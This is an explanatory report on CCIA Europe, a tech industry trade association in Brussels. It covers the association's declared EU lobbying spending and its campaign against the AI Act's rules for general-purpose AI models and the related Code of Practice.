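# CCIA Europe's lobbying spending and positions on the EU AI Act

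## What is CCIA Europe, and which AI rules concern its members?

CCIA Europe is the Brussels office of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association for technology companies based in Washington, DC. Its members include Google, Meta, Apple and Amazon. The office lobbies European Union (EU) institutions on digital law, including the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. CCIA Europe objected to parts of the Act's rules for the large models behind products such as chatbots, and in 2025 it began campaigning for a delay. In 2026 the EU adopted the AI Omnibus, which amended the Act to postpone parts of it. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, track the technology industry's lobbying spending in Brussels and want the Commission, the EU's executive, to give the industry's lobbyists less access.

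### A Washington association in Brussels

CCIA describes itself as an international, not-for-profit trade association, with its main office in Washington and others in Brussels and the United Kingdom. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), a lawsuit against a Texas law on app stores, CCIA says it is an entity under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code. That section covers business leagues and chambers of commerce, which have no shareholders to pay but are not charities, because they exist to promote their members' common business interests.

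Seven technology chief executives founded CCIA in 1972, according to its published timeline. For much of its early history, it worked against the dominant firms of the day. In 1973–74 it submitted a white paper on IBM's anti-competitive conduct in mainframe computers, and it worked with regulators before a US judge ruled in 1999 that Microsoft had abused its operating-system monopoly. Its members now include several dominant firms.

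The Brussels office opened in 2009, and CCIA Europe dates its part in EU policymaking from that year, though according to the association's own timeline it played a leading role in a European dispute over software patents in 2003. LobbyFacts' *Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA)* records that on 1 September 2011 it joined the EU's Transparency Register, where lobby groups declare their costs, staff and interests. Four people worked in the Brussels office at the time of CCIA Europe's *New Members* (2018), a press release about two companies joining. CCIA Europe listed nine posts there in April 2026, including an AI Policy Lead, and its staff list had grown to eleven by the second half of the year.

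The Texas complaint lists Google, Amazon and Apple as members. Agence Europe's *AI Act*, a June 2025 report by a Brussels news service, adds Meta and describes the members as large, mainly American digital companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Texas Faces Court Fight Over App-Store Rules for Minors* adds the chipmaker Intel. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, lists CCIA among its trade associations. Two more companies joined the European office in March 2026. It welcomed the rental platform Airbnb on 24 March (CCIA Europe, 2026) and then announced that Nscale, which builds data centres for training and running AI, had joined (CCIA Europe, 2026). It is less certain that Samsung Electronics and Zebra Technologies, the two companies in the 2018 press release, are still members, since a company can leave an association without announcing it.

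Four of these companies develop general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform many different tasks and which developers can build into many products. Google has Gemini, Meta has Llama, Amazon has Nova, and Apple makes the models behind the AI features of its phones and computers. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, all four were on the reported list of companies invited to special workshops for model providers while experts drafted the EU's code of practice for such models. The invitations suggest that the organisers expected the rules to apply to all four, though they don't settle any company's legal status. Airbnb, by contrast, is known for its booking platform, Cloudflare for its network and Nscale for computing capacity. The GPAI rules therefore directly concern a few very large members, while the Act's rules on particular uses of AI can apply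 to many more.

### How a trade association lobbies

EU laws begin as proposals from the Commission. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each adopt a position, and the three institutions then negotiate the final text in a trilogue. After adoption, the Commission writes guidelines, experts draft codes of practice, and standards bodies turn general duties into technical specifications. Lobby groups can comment on drafts and meet officials at every step.

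CCIA Europe's most formal tool is the position paper. Its seven-page *Position Paper on the European Commission’s Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes eight recommendations to Parliament and the Council, most of them tied to a numbered article of the proposal. One is that compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, should count as compliance with the AI Act's cybersecurity article. A legislator who agrees with such a request can turn it into an amendment with little work. Such papers also record what the association wanted at a known date, so readers can compare its requests with the law as adopted.

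CCIA Europe also responds to consultations. In 2026 it commented on an Austrian law restricting minors' access to video platforms, under the procedure for member states to notify the Commission of draft technical rules. It also signs joint statements with other organisations, which let a demand appear as the view of more than one sector.

CCIA Europe brings officials and companies together at a recurring European AI Roundtable in Brussels. EU policymakers attended both the 11 December 2025 edition, on the draft code of practice for the AI Act's transparency rules, and the 2 June 2026 edition, on copyright. The association also presented a "digital roadmap" for Cyprus's Council presidency in Nicosia, shortly before the country took over the rotating role in January 2026. It also runs public campaigns, including "Simplify EU Tech Rules", in which it urged the Commission to be more ambitious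 in cutting regulation.

Private meetings are the least documented part of CCIA Europe's lobbying. The old register entry archived by LobbyFacts shows 49 meetings with the Commission and five lobbyists with passes to the European Parliament. CCIA Europe also joined Ireland's lobbying register on 19 May 2026, according to Lobbying.ie's *Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA Europe)* (2026), about six weeks before Ireland's Council presidency began. A return on Lobbying.ie lists a meeting with James Geoghegan, a member of the Irish parliament, on the AI Omnibus, the timelines for business compliance and the implementation of the AI Act. Such returns give the subjects discussed but not what the lobbyist asked for or how the politician answered.

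CCIA Europe declares the yearly cost of its EU work as a range in the Transparency Register. Its members also lobby in their own names with separate budgets, so the association is one of several ways a company such as Google or Meta lobbies.

### The AI Act's rules on uses and on models

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a form of product-safety law. Its duties depended on a system's purpose and grew with the harm the system could do, and the adopted Act keeps this design. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, sets out four levels of risk. The highest level covers practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The original Act had eight bans, and the AI Omnibus added a ninth, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.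 Most AI systems fall into the lowest level, where they pose little or no risk and carry few duties.

High-risk systems rank just below banned ones and carry the heaviest duties of any lawful products under the Act. A system can be classed as high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive areas of use, including hiring, education, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Annex I lists existing product laws, such as those on machinery and medical devices, and the Act treats AI safety components of many products covered by those laws as high-risk. The provider, which develops the system, must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and show that the system conforms to the law before selling it. The deployer, which uses the system, has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning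 people to supervise it. A technology company can be a provider when it sells software for sorting job applications and a deployer when it buys such software to sort its own applicants.

Article 50 contains the transparency rules, which apply whether or not a system is high-risk. People talking to a chatbot must be able to tell that it is a machine. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI to mark its output so that software can detect it as artificial. Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes and, with exceptions, AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. These rules apply to companies that make image generators and assistants, and to companies that only use them to produce content.

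The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. A law built around intended uses fits such models badly, because their developers cannot list in advance everything that customers will do with them. The Council took up general-purpose AI in its position of December 2022, days after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Parliament followed in June 2023 with duties for what it called foundation models, and the negotiators agreed on a separate chapter in the trilogue that December. Under Article 53, the provider of a GPAI model has four main duties:

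- to write technical documentation of the model, including its training and testing, and supply it to the authorities on request;
- to give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way of respecting rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining;
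- to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation and information duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act applies that term only to the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them (including by deliberately trying to trigger unwanted behaviour), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering.

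These duties are general, and the GPAI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that ignored the code while claiming to obey the law could face a legal challenge, as The News International's *Tech giants push to dilute Europe's AI Act* explained while the code was being prepared. Industry therefore paid almost as much attention to the drafting of the code as to the drafting of the law.

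National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, while the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises GPAI models. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model, and the Commission can restrict a model's sale or fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the AI Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, the AI Office would also supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model, and AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. Google and Meta have both kinds of system. CCIA Europe welcomed the proposed change in its January 2026 paper, but wanted specialist authorities to keep control of high-risk systems under Annex I.

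### The original timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, the twentieth day after its publication in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July, as Article 113 requires. Press reports sometimes give another date, such as June 2024 in a Reuters report. The regulation is dated 13 June 2024 because it was signed that day. Companies had no duties under the Act when it entered into force, because Article 113 phases them in over three years.

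| Date in the original Act | What began to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices; duty to ensure that staff understand AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of GPAI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including high-risk systems under Annex III and Article 50; the Commission's enforcement powers over GPAI models |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk systems under Annex I; end of the transition period for GPAI models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

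The duties therefore applied to GPAI providers for a year before the Commission could fine them. The main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus changed that date beforehand. When CCIA Europe called for a pause in June 2025, the GPAI duties were due to apply in five weeks and the main high-risk rules in a little over a year.

### The two campaign groups

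Much of the published research on technology lobbying in Brussels comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, which is based there, and the German group LobbyControl. Together they run LobbyFacts, a database that archives entries from the Transparency Register, so readers can follow a lobby group's declarations over several years, even after the group has replaced an entry there.

The press tends to describe the pair in neutral or approving terms. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, calls them NGOs, and Euronews (2025) calls them transparency watchdogs. Both groups also want political change. They have demanded that the Commission "stop granting privileged access to industry lobbyists" and listen more to civil society, which includes them. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The EU’s lobby league table* (2025), a joint analysis of the companies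 and associations that declare more than €1 million a year, covers both who the big spenders are and "what to do about them".

Despite these aims, anyone can check the groups' figures against the register, because they come from the lobbyists' own declarations. The groups' claims need more caution when they go beyond the declarations, such as when they judge the declared totals to be substantial underestimates or attribute a change in the law to lobbying. CCIA Europe's papers need the same caution, because they are reliable on what the association wanted but partisan on what the rules would do. The association has declined at least one invitation to respond to its critics, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *CCIA did not respond*. The centre, which asks companies to respond to allegations against them, had invited CCIA to comment on two Corporate Europe Observatory publications,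 including one about the technology industry's part in what the publication called a roll-back of digital rights.

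## How much does CCIA Europe declare spending on EU lobbying?

CCIA Europe declared spending €400,000–499,999 on EU lobbying in 2018, the most recent year with a confirmed range. The range comes from Transparency Register entry 15987896534-82, which LobbyFacts archived. CCIA now has a different register number, 281864052407-46. The 2018 figure predates the 2021 proposal for the AI Act, so it includes no spending on lobbying over the Act.

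### The 2018 entry

CCIA declared four full-time lobbyists, which matches the size of its Brussels office that year. Its declared spending works out to €100,000–125,000 per lobbyist. It had five Parliament passes, one more than its number of declared lobbyists. Today's rules require a registrant to count every pass holder, though a change of staff could explain the difference.

The entry's 49 Commission meetings are probably a running total, because the campaign groups count meetings from 2014 onwards. They also cover only the Commission's top level. According to *The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy and colleagues, 2021), the Commission at the time published the meetings of commissioners, their private offices and directors-general. A conversation with the junior official drafting a text would not have been counted.

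*The Lobby Network*, a joint study by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, also ranked the digital industry's trade associations by the lower end of their declared ranges. CCIA came fourth:

| Association | Lower end of declared range |
|---|---|
| DigitalEurope | €1,250,000 |
| DOT Europe | €500,000 |
| BSA – The Software Alliance | €500,000 |
| CCIA | €400,000 |
| IAB Europe | €300,000 |
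| Bitkom | €300,000 |
| Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) | €200,000 |

The study used register data from April to June 2021, but its figure for CCIA may repeat the 2018 declaration. Bank and colleagues warn that some of the register's data was one or two years old. LobbyFacts' archived entry, from a database that then ran to September 2021, still lists 2018 as CCIA's financial year.

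CCIA Europe's staff has nearly tripled since 2018, so its declared spending range has probably risen, as ITI's has. ITI, which like CCIA has its headquarters in the United States, declared €600,000–699,999 for the year to November 2023, according to LobbyFacts' *ITI*. This is three times its figure in the 2021 study. Anyone wanting a full yearly series for CCIA would have to build it from the earlier declarations kept on the EU's open data portal, data.europa.eu.

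### How a lobby group works out its range

A trade association estimates what it spent on EU lobbying in its last closed financial year and picks the bracket that contains the sum. The public sees the bracket but not the calculation, although the register's secretariat can ask about it. Under the EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines*, the estimate should include:

- pay and benefits, in proportion to the time staff spend on lobbying;
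- a matching share of rent, equipment and other office costs;
- campaigns, advertising, events and publications;
- travel and fees for attending meetings and events;
- consultancies and law firms hired to lobby;
- part of the fees paid to other associations that lobby.

In one example from the guidelines, three employees spend 40, 20 and 10 hours a week on lobbying. Their total of 70 hours equals 1.75 full-time equivalents, based on a 40-hour week. In another, an organisation with 25 employees, five full-time equivalents on lobbying and office costs of €100,000 declares a fifth of those costs, or €20,000.

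The register defines lobbying broadly, including writing position papers and commissioning studies as well as meeting officials. It excludes advising clients on how to comply with existing law and answering an institution's direct requests for data. Lobbying on EU law counts wherever it happens, but Bank and colleagues found that registrants often leave out their work on national governments. A declared spending figure could therefore omit activities like CCIA Europe's meeting with an Irish member of parliament about the AI Omnibus.

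### Why members' budgets cannot simply be added

Companies should declare part of their association fees as lobbying costs. If a company pays an association €100,000 a year and the association devotes 60% of its work to EU lobbying, the company declares €60,000. The association also declares the €60,000 when it spends it on lobbying, so adding the two declarations gives €120,000 for €60,000 of lobbying. The guidelines openly allow this "double counting" to avoid understating the money involved.

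Adding Google's or Meta's budget to CCIA's would therefore count some money twice. The overlap is limited to the fees, since CCIA's figure doesn't include the companies' own lobbyists and consultants. But the form has no separate line for fees, so an outsider can't subtract them. The problem also affects industry-wide totals. LobbyControl's *lobby network top 20*, a list of organisations linked to the top twenty companies, includes CCIA.

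### Why there is no AI Act budget

A registrant lists the EU laws it tries to influence but declares one spending range for all of them. In its old entry, CCIA listed copyright, competition, tax, online platforms, data protection, government surveillance, trade and telecommunications. More recently, CCIA Europe has campaigned on the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act and the Digital Networks Act, and its Irish return on Lobbying.ie lists talks with officials about data centres' energy use and replaceable batteries. The same employee may work on several of these issues in a week, so any figure for CCIA's spending on the AI Act would rest on a guess about how its staff divide their time.

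### The totals for the technology industry

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl have added up the digital industry's declared lobbying budgets three times, at two-year intervals. In 2026 they also published a total for only the largest spenders.

| Year | Who is included | Declared total |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 612 digital companies, groups and associations | €97 million |
| 2023 | 651 companies and associations | €113 million |
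| 2025 | 733 registered groups | €151 million |
| 2026 | The 23 largest tech spenders | €73 million |

For the first study, Bank and colleagues began with 1,277 companies and groups in the register that had declared an interest in the digital economy. They kept those whose business was digital technology or services, then added missing firms from a Forbes list and from the membership lists of trade associations, including CCIA Europe. They counted 69 companies from other sectors, such as Bayer and Bosch, among the 612 but left their budgets out of the €97 million. For nearly every registrant, they used the lower end of the declared range, but for those in the lowest bracket, below €10,000, they used the midpoint. The groups used the same rule for 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow*.

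The groups call this a conservative estimate. Their treatment of the ranges makes the totals too low, but including both companies and the associations they pay makes them too high, because the fees can appear twice. The declarations don't include enough detail to calculate the size of either error.

Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* puts the rise at 33.6% between 2023 and 2025, and 55.6% over four years. Part of the rise comes from counting more groups, as the latest total covers 733 registered groups, a fifth more than in 2021 (TechCentral.ie, 2025). Inflation accounts for some of the rest. The biggest companies also declared much more. Meta went from €5.5 million in the 2021 study to €8 million in 2023 and at least €10 million in 2025. The ten largest spenders declared €49 million in 2025, according to Euronews. DigitalEurope was the only trade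 association among them.

The €73 million for 2026 leaves out hundreds of smaller budgets that were counted in the €151 million, so it doesn't show that spending halved. It comes from *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), also published by LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, which uses data from 11 May 2026 and covers only companies and associations that declared at least €1 million. Across all industries, 173 registrants met that threshold and declared a total of €381.75 million. The 23 in technology had the highest total of any sector, ahead of finance at €66.75 million, and declared 57.8% more than in 2020.

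It is unconfirmed whether CCIA is one of the 23. LobbyControl's text says the association's demands resemble the Commission's Digital Omnibus, but gives no budget for it. CCIA's 2018 spending range was less than half the €1 million threshold. But if all eleven people on its 2026 staff list lobbied full time at the 2018 cost per lobbyist, its budget would be between €1.1 million and €1.4 million. Some of them probably do other work, and costs have risen since 2018, so this calculation shows only that CCIA can't be ruled out based on its 2018 range.

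### CCIA's figure beside Meta's and the industry's

The fairest comparison uses the 2021 study, which took all its figures from the register in the same few months. CCIA's €400,000 was about 7% of the €5.5 million that Facebook, now Meta, declared, and about 0.4% of the industry's €97 million. The same €400,000 is at most 4% of Meta's budget in the 2025 figures and less than 0.3% of the industry's €151 million. These lower percentages probably understate CCIA's relative spending, because they compare a 2018 declaration with totals published seven years later.

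Spending per lobbyist varies widely. ITI's declaration works out at €100,000–117,000 for each of its six full-time equivalents, close to CCIA's figure for 2018. The industry average in 2025 was about €170,000, based on the 890 full-time lobbyists reported in Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. Facebook's figure in 2021 was more than €390,000. Large companies also hire consultancies, which raises their spending per in-house lobbyist. Google spent €1.28 million on twelve consultancies, nearly a quarter of its lobbying budget, according to Bank and colleagues.

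### Can the declarations be trusted?

Registration is legally voluntary but hard to avoid, because commissioners and their private offices may meet only registered lobbyists, and a long-term Parliament pass also requires registration. The secretariat checks new entries and can investigate complaints. If it finds that a registrant has broken the code of conduct, it can remove the entry, ban the registrant from returning for up to two years and publish the decision. The guidelines list no fines, but removal would still hurt CCIA, whose work depends on meeting officials.

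The campaign groups have long argued that these checks are too weak. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Complaint to EU lobby transparency register* (2022) reported hundreds of implausible entries. The groups complained again in February 2025 about 28 named companies and organisations. After the secretariat investigated, 17 updated their spending, seven lost their entries and four confirmed that their information was correct, according to The Brussels Times' *Major companies found to be misreporting EU lobbying spending*. Nestlé had under-declared its spending by €850,000 and the chemical company Yara by €600,000, but neither paid a penalty.

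By the groups' own count, the complaint led to changes worth €47.745 million: €23.145 million in reductions, €22.15 million in removed entries and only €2.45 million in increases. About 95% of the corrected money had therefore been over-declared. One removed entry belonged to Charleroi Entreprendre, a Belgian business-support organisation that had declared up to €2 million but had no Parliament passes or registered meetings. The total partly reflects which entries the groups chose to report, and a single mistaken entry can be worth millions, but the corrections show that errors in the register can inflate spending totals as well as reduce them. For the 2026 league, the groups left out 16 of the 189 registrants above the threshold because their budgets looked implausibly high.

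Neither LobbyControl nor The Brussels Times names CCIA among the 28, though they name only some of them. The groups usually test for under-reporting by comparing a declared budget with the number of lobbyists it would have to pay for. In 2026 they questioned Danone's declaration of €50,000–99,999 for at least 2.5 full-time equivalents (at most €40,000 each) and the arms manufacturer Leonardo's declaration of €300,000–399,999 for seven (at most about €57,000 each). CCIA's €100,000–125,000 per lobbyist in 2018 looks plausible by comparison.

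That test can miss campaigns, studies and events, whose cost doesn't depend on the number of staff. LobbyControl suspects that trade associations in particular declare only a fraction of what they spend on influencing the EU. It gives the example of CropLife, the European pesticide association, which says most of its budget goes on activities other than lobbying, including scientific studies and advice to members. LobbyControl argues that some of these activities could still count under the register's broad definition.

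## What did CCIA Europe argue against the rules for general-purpose AI?

CCIA Europe argued that the risks of AI come from how people use it, so the AI Act should regulate high-risk uses and leave the underlying models largely alone. Throughout the 2023 negotiations, it opposed separate duties for the developers of foundation models, Parliament's term for large general-purpose models. After the EU adopted such duties, the association argued that the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice went beyond them, especially on copyright and outside testing.

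### From the 2021 proposal to Parliament's vote

CCIA largely accepted the basic design of the 2021 proposal. Before the Commission published it, CCIA had asked that new requirements cover only a narrowly defined set of high-risk applications. In its response to the proposal, CCIA supported the risk-based approach, asked for more clarity about the bans, and recommended a proper risk assessment to decide whether a particular use was high-risk. CCIA's announcement, probably from early 2022, doesn't mention general-purpose AI, for which the proposal had no separate rules.

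Slovenia, then holding the Council presidency, drafted a first article on general-purpose AI in November 2021, and proposals to impose requirements on such systems followed in 2022. That September, ten trade associations urged the EU institutions to reject those proposals, in a statement organised by the software industry group BSA (2022). It isn't clear whether CCIA Europe was one of the ten. The Council's position of December 2022 would have applied some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the Commission to adapt them later.

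Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 went further and would have required every provider of a foundation model to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law (Article 28b). On the same day, CCIA Europe accused Parliament of leaving the risk-based approach and extending strict rules to applications with little or no risk. It wanted the Act to stay technology-neutral and warned against targeting innovative systems "only because they attract a lot of media attention", an apparent reference to ChatGPT.

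### What it wanted in the trilogue

A month later, CCIA Europe set out its case in detail in *Towards a balanced and future-proof AI Act* (2023), a position paper for the trilogue. It preferred the Council's text to Parliament's, but thought even the Council's definition of general-purpose AI was too broad, because it could cover simple models that recognise straight lines and basic shapes. It proposed that specific duties apply only when a model met the Act's test for a high-risk system and was deployed in an Annex III area, such as hiring.

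The paper objected to four of Parliament's duties in particular:

| Duty in Parliament's text | CCIA Europe's reason for opposing it | Change it sought |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and reduce a wide range of risks | It went far beyond the duties for high-risk systems | Duties for high-risk uses only |
| Involve independent experts | It was disproportionate and unworkable | No such duty |
| Publish a summary of copyrighted training data | It was impossible for models trained on the open web, and could expose trade secrets | No new copyright rules in the Act |
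| Disclose AI-generated content and guard against illegal output | Deployers best understand the final use and context | Put these duties on deployers |

CCIA Europe wanted to move some duties from model providers to deployers. For example, it argued that the disclosure and content-safety rules should apply to ChatGPT and not to the underlying GPT-3 model. OpenAI makes both, so it would have had these duties either way. The change would have mattered more when another company built a chatbot on OpenAI's model, because the duties would have shifted to that company. It could label and filter the output but couldn't retrain the model, and Parliament wanted providers to build safeguards into the training.

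The association also wanted to exempt providers that prohibited high-risk uses in their instructions. The Council had offered this exemption to providers of general-purpose systems who acted in good faith. CCIA Europe wanted to extend it to foundation models. It also wanted to extend it to models that a company used only in its own services, arguing that the company would keep full control of them. Even with that control, a model inside one company's search engine or social network can affect millions of people.

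CCIA Europe accepted that providers should give companies further down the supply chain technical documentation and help with compliance. If legislators insisted on a separate layer of duties for foundation models, it asked them to make those duties proportionate and technically feasible. It also wanted the rules to exempt models already on the market unless someone substantially modified them.

CCIA Europe partly overstated its copyright objection. It claimed that the summary "would amount to disclosing all the content on the internet", but Parliament had asked for a summary, not the content itself. Complying would still have been difficult in practice. Copyright exists without registration, so a company that has collected billions of web pages can't easily tell which ones are protected.

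In September 2023, CCIA Europe led 15 associations in issuing the *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation*. They again called for rules on high-risk uses only, and asked that developers be free to forbid such uses or to "limit liability for actions by third parties". CCIA Europe named critical infrastructure and healthcare as examples of areas the strict rules should cover.

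By then, governments were also divided. On 10 November, the talks reached a deadlock because Germany, France and Italy refused tighter rules for foundation models, according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). Ten days later, the three countries called for "mandatory self regulation" through codes, according to ITPro's *European AI startups risk being "regulated out of existence"*.

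CCIA and five other associations signed the *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* on 27 November 2023. They objected to new copyright requirements and to proposals for singling out "highly capable" or "high impact" models, arguing that the criteria for these models had no clear link to the risk of the finished system. They also asked for a formal mechanism for model providers to tell deployers about a model's capabilities and limitations.

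The negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 December. CCIA Europe's *AI Act Negotiations Result in Half-Baked EU Deal* (2023) complained of "stringent obligations" on developers of cutting-edge technologies and said speed had prevailed over quality. The association welcomed one change to the high-risk rules, which lets developers show that a system in a listed area doesn't pose a high risk. When member states' diplomats approved the final wording in February, CCIA Europe (2024) said many of the new rules remained unclear.

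### Does the risk lie in the use or in the model?

The case for regulating uses rather than models is that risk depends on the use. The same model might summarise meeting notes and rank job applicants, but only the ranking can keep someone from getting a job. The employer knows who the applicants are, how much weight the ranking carries and whether anyone checks it, while the model's developer may know none of this. Strict rules for the model could also raise the cost of summarising notes, which is harmless.

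Another weakness of the Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations is that it measures the computation used in training, not the harm a model can do, and a smaller model may be more dangerous than a larger one. The Act lets the Commission designate smaller models as posing systemic risk, and it lets a provider argue that its model poses no such risk despite crossing the threshold.

Supporters of duties on the model itself replied that deployers cannot solve some problems. Only the provider can document how it trained the model, and test and correct it before other companies build on it. If a model has learned to rate women's applications lower, every recruitment tool built on it may inherit the flaw, and each deployer would have to discover it separately. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) cited a Stanford University paper that listed biases within foundation models among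 their risks. It also cited a Stanford study of how well providers met Parliament's proposed requirements, which found that providers "rarely disclose adequate information" about their data, computing power and deployment.

Academics and civil society groups pressed for more attention to the models as well. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Act and General Purpose AI* (2023) collected their recommendations from a July 2023 workshop that AlgorithmWatch held with a University of Amsterdam research group.

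CCIA partly conceded the point in the November statement. If deployers need information about a model's limits to obey the law, its provider must have some duty to supply it, even before anyone knows how deployers will use the model. The disagreement was over how much more to require.

Regulating only high-risk uses also misses some deliberate misuse. The Annex III rules cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so they would not apply when someone asks a general chatbot for help with a cyberattack. The provider can test for this kind of misuse and restrict it. CCIA Europe's argument is therefore strong against putting the full high-risk duties on every general-purpose model, but much weaker against requiring tests of the most capable ones.

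### The fight over the Code of Practice

After the EU adopted the Act, the dispute moved to the code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to Euronews, the Commission appointed thirteen experts to draft the code, and about 1,000 participants could give feedback. CCIA Europe presented its early concerns through a lawyer, Yann Padova, at an event in October 2024 (CCIA Europe, *European AI Roundtable Tackles Challenges in Drafting GPAI Code of Practice*, 2024).

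Padova complained that model providers made up only 5% of participants even though the Act gives them a larger role than other groups. Article 56 does separate providers' role from that of other groups, but it provides only that the AI Office "may invite" providers to take part and guarantees them no share of the seats. Padova also wanted to keep copyright, internal risk management and third-party audits out of the code, arguing that they fell outside the Act.

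That objection was weak for the first two subjects. The Washington think tank CSIS explains in *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that the code was meant to add detail to Articles 53 and 55. Article 53 requires a copyright policy, and Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks. CCIA Europe could reasonably dispute how far particular measures went, but the law covered both subjects.

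CCIA Europe had a better case on third-party audits. Article 55 requires evaluations of models with systemic risk but does not require outsiders to carry them out, and Recital 114 mentions "internal or independent external testing" as alternatives. When the second draft of the code appeared in December 2024, the association argued in *EU’s GPAI Code* (2024) that it revived two ideas legislators had rejected, compulsory third-party assessment and different treatment of smaller and larger developers. The association also said that the draft endangered trade secrets and that participants had had only ten days to review the previous version. It asked the Commission to take control of the process and allow more time for comments.

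The third draft of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in March 2025, contained two commitments for all providers and 16 more for providers of models with systemic risk (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). CCIA's Boniface de Champris saw "limited progress" but objected to the copyright and transparency measures and to "burdensome external risk assessments" (Kroet, *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code*, 2025). Others thought the draft was too weak. News Media Europe, a publishers' association, questioned whether it was better than no code, and the Centre for Democracy & Technology Europe objected that providers could treat serious risks to fundamental rights as optional.

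By June 2025, CCIA Europe was mainly asking for more time. Its consultation response, *Making the Apply AI Strategy work* (2025), asked the Commission to postpone the GPAI rules because the code, the official guidelines and the template for training-data summaries were all missing less than two months before the duties began. Later that month, the association publicly called for a wider pause. The response also asked for references in the Act that extend some copyright measures beyond the EU to be removed, arguing that copyright is territorial and that the measures were technically and economically infeasible. For rights holders, dropping them would have opened a loophole, since a company could train a model where EU opt-outs don't apply and then sell it in Europe.

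The final code came out on 10 July 2025. CCIA Europe acknowledged that its safety chapter was clearer, but said that the code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers". It gave external evaluations as one example and said that the copyright chapter had become worse. It objected to three measures there:

- procedures for handling complaints from rights holders;
- specific requirements for search engines;
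- vague processes for developing new ways to opt out of AI training.

The search-engine measure, which directly concerns Google, encourages signatories with search engines to make sure that a website's opt-out from AI training doesn't harm its indexing in search. CCIA Europe also warned that the code would leave signatories worse off than non-signatories, and asked for "a fair compliance window". Creative-industry groups had the opposite complaint and asked the Commission to reconsider parts of the code, the guidelines and the template, according to Digital Watch's *Creative industries raise concerns over the EU AI Act*.

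The argument over outside testing continued after the code was finished. In April 2026 the Commission consulted on how it would inspect models itself. In *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), CCIA Europe said that access to a model should be a last resort, after requests for documents had proved insufficient. It preferred access through a programming interface, which lets officials query a model without receiving its source code or weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). It also opposed letting the Commission make providers stop recording who accessed a model, because those records help protect the model from theft.

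### What the final rules contain

CCIA Europe lost on its main demand, but several of its narrower requests resemble what the EU adopted.

| CCIA Europe's demand | Is it in the final rules? |
|---|---|
| Duties only for high-risk uses | No. Article 53 applies to GPAI models whatever their use |
| Exemption for providers that forbid high-risk uses | No, for GPAI models |
| Documentation for companies that build on a model | Yes, in Article 53 |
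| No new copyright duties | No. Providers need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of training content |
| No compulsory independent experts | Partly. The Act doesn't require providers to use them, but the code calls for external evaluation of models with systemic risk, with exceptions |
| Exemption for models already on the market | Partly. Their providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply |

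Unlike Parliament's version, the training summary covers training content in general, so providers don't have to sort copyrighted works from the rest. Recital 107 suggests listing the main data collections and describing the other sources, which is far less than CCIA Europe warned of in 2023.

The association's largest members disagreed about whether to sign the code. Google committed to signing and Meta refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a web page on the drafting process. The Commission's list of signatories from August 2025 also includes Amazon, but not Apple. At least two members therefore accepted a code that their association had called disproportionate. Meta and Apple still have to meet the Act's duties for any GPAI models they provide, but by other means.

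### What the campaign groups found

Corporate Europe Observatory's evidence is strongest on access to policymakers. *Byte by byte* counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and trade associations, twelve with civil society and one with academics. Members of the European Parliament reported 277 such meetings, 185 of them with industry and trade associations. The busiest month was March 2023, when the lead negotiators proposed classing systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. These figures combine companies with associations, so they don't show how many of the meetings were with CCIA Europe.

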